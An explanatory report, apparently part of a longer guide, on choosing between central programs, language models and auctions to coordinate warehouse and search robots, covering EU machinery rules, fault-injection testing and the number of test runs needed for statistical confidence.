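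*Alpha* (Joy, 2026) directly compares a scripted planner with a language model, using a simulated robot arm that moved blocks while the researcher caused faults such as a slipping grip. The arm succeeded in 64% of 75 runs with the scripted planner and 44% of 75 with the language model. This is weaker evidence for the scripted planner than it looks, because the whole gap came from runs in which the test corrupted the planner's written output, a step that the scripted planner skipped. In the other 60 runs for each planner, both succeeded 55% of the time.

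However, the perimeter team did as well when the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol had more authority as when the low-cost model had little. A conventional program also needs the job specified in numbers. If someone asks the robots to "make room for the ambulance crew", a person or a language model must work out what that involves before the program can start.

The conventional view is therefore convincing for routine work, but a single wrong decision is still a risk. For example, if the language model names the wrong pallet, the program will send the best two robots to it. For urgent or unusual jobs, an operator should see how the model has interpreted the request before the robots move.

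### Six robots on a reliable network

Suppose the most important measure for the warehouse is how long urgent jobs go without the robots they need. The figures below are invented for illustration and cover 1,000 hours of work. Each entry is the number of failures multiplied by their length in minutes.

| Cause | Central conventional program | Central language model | Auction among the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
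| The server stops | 2 × 10 = 20 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 0 |
| A wrong decision leaves a job undone | 5 × 5 = 25 | 15 × 5 = 75 | 12 × 5 = 60 |
| A lost message leaves a job undone | 0 | 0 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| **Total minutes** | **45** | **95** | **65** |

The auction makes more wrong decisions than the central program because each robot bids using its own map, which may be out of date. Given these figures, the warehouse should use a central conventional program.

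Different assumptions would reverse that choice:

- The auction wins if the server stops more than four times in 1,000 hours, or if each of the two outages lasts more than 20 minutes.
- The auction also wins if better maps cut its wrong decisions from 12 to seven.
- The central language model wins if a stronger model cuts its wrong decisions from 15 to four or fewer.

The aisle is a clearer case. Suppose two robots want it at the same time 50 times a day, and the warehouse works ten hours a day. That makes 5,000 disputes in 1,000 hours. If the robots' language models fail to settle 1% of them, and each failure blocks the aisle for five minutes, the aisle is blocked for 250 minutes. A reservation program on the same server would halt traffic for 20 minutes over the same period.

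Dialogue would do better only if it failed in fewer than four of the 5,000 disputes. Even then, the program would have an advantage, because robots stay out of the aisle when it fails, while a failed negotiation can leave two robots inside. A second aisle or a passing bay would weaken the case for central reservations, since one dispute would no longer block the only route.

### A search team with intermittent radio

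Suppose six ground robots are searching a damaged building for survivors. A base station stands outside, and each robot is out of contact with it 40% of the time. Robots that are close together can usually still reach one another.

Under central control, a robot that loses contact finishes its last order and then waits. Under decentralised control, it chooses another room, but it may pick one that a teammate has already searched. These formulas give the share of working time that the team loses, where *u* is the share of time out of contact. The numbers are again illustrative:

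Central: 0.02 + 0.5u

Decentralised: 0.04 + 0.2u

With *u* = 0.4, the central team loses 22% of its time and the decentralised team 12%. For six robots, that is 79 robot-minutes an hour compared with 43. Central control is better only if the robots are out of contact less than about 7% of the time.

Longer orders could also reverse the result. The formula for central control assumes that robots wait for half of the time they are out of contact. If the base station gives each robot a list of rooms long enough to cut this to less than a quarter, central control does better even at *u* = 0.4.

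This suggests a hybrid in which the base station divides the building into zones before the robots enter, and each robot chooses the order of the rooms in its zone. When robots meet, they exchange lists of searched rooms and auction the remaining rooms.

A false report can matter more here than wasted time. If R2 wrongly reports that a room is empty and the team crosses it off, nobody may look there again. Suppose each search misses a survivor 10% of the time, and errors are independent. If the chance that a room holds a survivor is *p*, a first search finds someone with probability 0.9*p*, and a second search adds only 0.09*p*. The team should therefore search every room once before repeating any, unless some rooms are much more likely to hold people. But it should keep searched rooms on the list for a second look with a different sensor.

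A central reservation program would work badly on the stairs, because a robot out of contact could not request a place or give one up. With a local rule, robots can give way to one that is leaving, since it may need to report a survivor, and use robot numbers to settle ties. If engineers install radio relays that cover every staircase, central reservations become practical.

A robot that stops as soon as it loses contact may block the stairs for firefighters, and its findings will not reach them. It should finish its current room, if that is safe, and then return to the last place where it had a signal. Its own sensors and controller must still stop it for people and obstacles on the way.

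### What the rules require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It treats several machines as one if they work towards the same end and are controlled so that they function as a whole. Six robots under one planner would probably meet that definition, and two robots lifting one pallet almost certainly would.

| Requirement | Consequence for a robot team |
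|---|---|
| The risk assessment must cover interactions between machines that function as a whole | Testing R1 and R2 separately is not enough |
| Errors in the logic of the control system must not lead to hazardous situations | A mistake by a planner can count, even if no part of a robot breaks |
| Loss of a network or wireless link must not lead to hazardous situations | Robots need a safe response when their planner is silent |
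| An emergency stop must not create additional risks | Halting every robot at once may be wrong if one is on an escape route |
| Stop controls must also be able to stop linked equipment if it would be dangerous for that equipment to continue | Stopping R3 must also stop R4 while they carry the pallet |
| An autonomous mobile machine must perform its own safety functions, even when a person gives it orders remotely | Stopping for a worker cannot depend on a cloud service |
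| An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles, or both | A search robot needs detection, because nobody can fence off survivors |

Read strictly, the regulation's rules on supervision could stop one of the search team's robots whenever it lost its signal. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a function that lets a supervisor receive information from it remotely, and it must not be able to operate when that function is inactive. However, the regulation defines the function as "remote non permanent surveillance", which may allow gaps in contact. It also exempts machines designed specifically for the police or the military, but a fire service would need to settle with the manufacturer how the rules apply to its robots.

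None of these provisions mentions foundation models, but the regulation sets stricter assessment procedures for safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this includes a language model that does not change after training, but keeping language models out of safety functions avoids the question.

Under another provision, manufacturers must set the limits of safety functions in the risk assessment, and the machine must not change its settings or rules in a way that could cause a hazard. This could affect safety checks that write their own rules, such as RoboGuard and RoboSafe. Letting a model add a stricter rule may be acceptable, but letting it drop a necessary one would not be.

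In July 2026, the European Union exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add comparable requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that harmonised standards for AI under the regulation are not yet available, but that the regulation's general safety requirements still apply. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because workers can be killed or seriously injured when AI that protects them fails.

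The new requirements will cover high-risk AI that is a safety component or is itself a machine under the regulation. A language model that only allocates tasks may not be covered, even though its mistake could leave a fire exit blocked. In that case, the main legal protection may be the general rule about errors in control logic.

Two international standards give more specific guidance. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and their systems, and ISO (2023) lists autonomous mobile robots among its examples. The 2023 edition replaced one that ISO (2020) now marks as withdrawn. The scope describes types of vehicle and does not single out those that use a foundation model, so the standard would still apply to R1 if a language model chose its destination. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots and the cells they work in. It becomes relevant if the warehouse adds robot arms, but it focuses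 on the safety of the robot and its installation, not on how a language model should divide work among a fleet.

### A fault-injection plan

Engineers can test the chosen design by causing failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. *MA-Mesh* (2026) tests teams of language-model agents this way by stopping agents without warning, altering their prompts and corrupting their messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs each fault with the system's expected response. For example, if an agent crashes, the coordinator should give its task to another agent.

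The plan below applies both ideas to the warehouse. The time limits are examples, and a real warehouse would have to set its own.

| Fault | How to cause it | Measure | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner stops | Switch off the server while R1 is in the aisle | Time until the aisle is empty | R1 leaves within 30 seconds, and no other robot enters |
| The planner is late | Hold back every answer for ten seconds | Expired orders that robots carry out, and time to finish the job | No expired orders, and the exit is clear within five minutes |
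| Messages drop in bursts | Block the link to the dock for 15 seconds at a time | Jobs with too many or too few robots | Two robots never hold the aisle, and every urgent job has the right number of robots within 30 seconds of the link's return |
| One report is false | Make R2 report "clear" while a dummy lies in the aisle | Robots that enter, and their distance from the dummy | No robot enters because of R2's report alone |
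| Two robots meet in the aisle | Override the reservation program and send in R1 and R2 from opposite ends | Shortest distance between them, and time until the aisle is clear | No contact, and the aisle is clear within 60 seconds without human help |
| A robot drops out | Switch off R4 just before it and R3 lift the pallet | Time until another robot replaces it | R3 does not lift alone, and the exit is clear within five minutes |
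| The model changes | Install the new model and repeat the other six tests from the same starting positions | Runs in which the outcome changes | The team still meets every condition above |

A 15-second loss of contact is normal for the search team, so its tests should include losses of ten minutes or more and a robot that never comes back.

The test of a late planner should time the whole job, because a small delay can lengthen the job by much more than the delay itself. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) reports tests that delayed one model call by one second in a team of software agents. The whole job took 48 seconds longer on average, with a median of 14 seconds, though some of that increase may be ordinary variation between runs.

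### Faults that are easy to miss

Engineers have to confirm that each fault happened as intended. Joy requested sensor delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the system had stored only half a second of data, so every delay was half a second. Without that check, the robot would have appeared able to cope with much longer delays.

Each run with a fault needs a matching run without one, from the same starting positions. Otherwise, engineers may blame the fault for a task that would have failed anyway.

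The effect of a communication fault also depends on when it occurs. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected communication faults into teams of software agents that did web, programming and office tasks. In one set of website tasks, agents working in a single chain still succeeded in 72% of runs after losing the result of a search, because they could often search again. They never succeeded after losing the message that passed on the final evidence. Engineers should therefore test the warehouse robots by blocking messages at several points, including just before R1 enters the aisle.

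Zhou and colleagues found that 21% of failures with complete records produced no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76% when part of a message was missing, because the rest still looked normal. A useful extra test would be to shorten R2's report from "dock end of the aisle clear" to "aisle clear". The team passes if it asks about the other end before R1 enters.

A run can also succeed despite a mistake. In one set of tests with faulty messages, all the runs with one team layout succeeded, but in 97% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. If R1 enters the aisle because of a false report and happens to meet nobody, the run should still count as a failure.

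The same study suggests that a second route for information can help more than a better model. Adding a direct route from the agent that collected the evidence to the one that made the decision recovered 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model recovered at most 4.5%. The warehouse could send R2's camera data straight to the reservation program as well as to the planner. This would help if the planner loses or distorts the report, but not if the camera misses the worker, because both routes would carry the same error.

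Retries need a test of their own. In 18 runs with a single chain of agents, checking the evidence and fetching it again repaired every failure when only the first message was faulty, but none when the fault also affected the replacement messages. A test in which the radio fault ends before the robot tries again is therefore too easy.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the team passes one of these tests 300 times in a row. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that still gives a 5% chance of this result is:

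p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

So 300 runs without a failure rule out a rate above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.9%. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of runs:

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the situation arises. If two robots compete for the aisle 50 times a day, that rate means one failure every two days. Showing that failures happen less than once a year would take about 55,000 runs without a failure.

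The runs also have to be independent. If engineers run each of 30 starting positions ten times, the repeats may nearly always end the same way. The 300 runs could then give little more information than 30, and a failure rate of almost 10% would still be plausible. The limit also applies only to situations like those in the tests, and engineers have to run the tests again if they change the model.

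Running each of the seven tests 300 times, at five minutes a run, would take 175 hours even if the last test were no longer than the others. Most of the runs will have to be simulated, since many simulations can run at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends increasing exposure to harm in stages. For the warehouse, that could mean moving from simulation to real robots in an empty building, with a dummy in place of the worker, and then to a single shift with a person ready to stop the robots.
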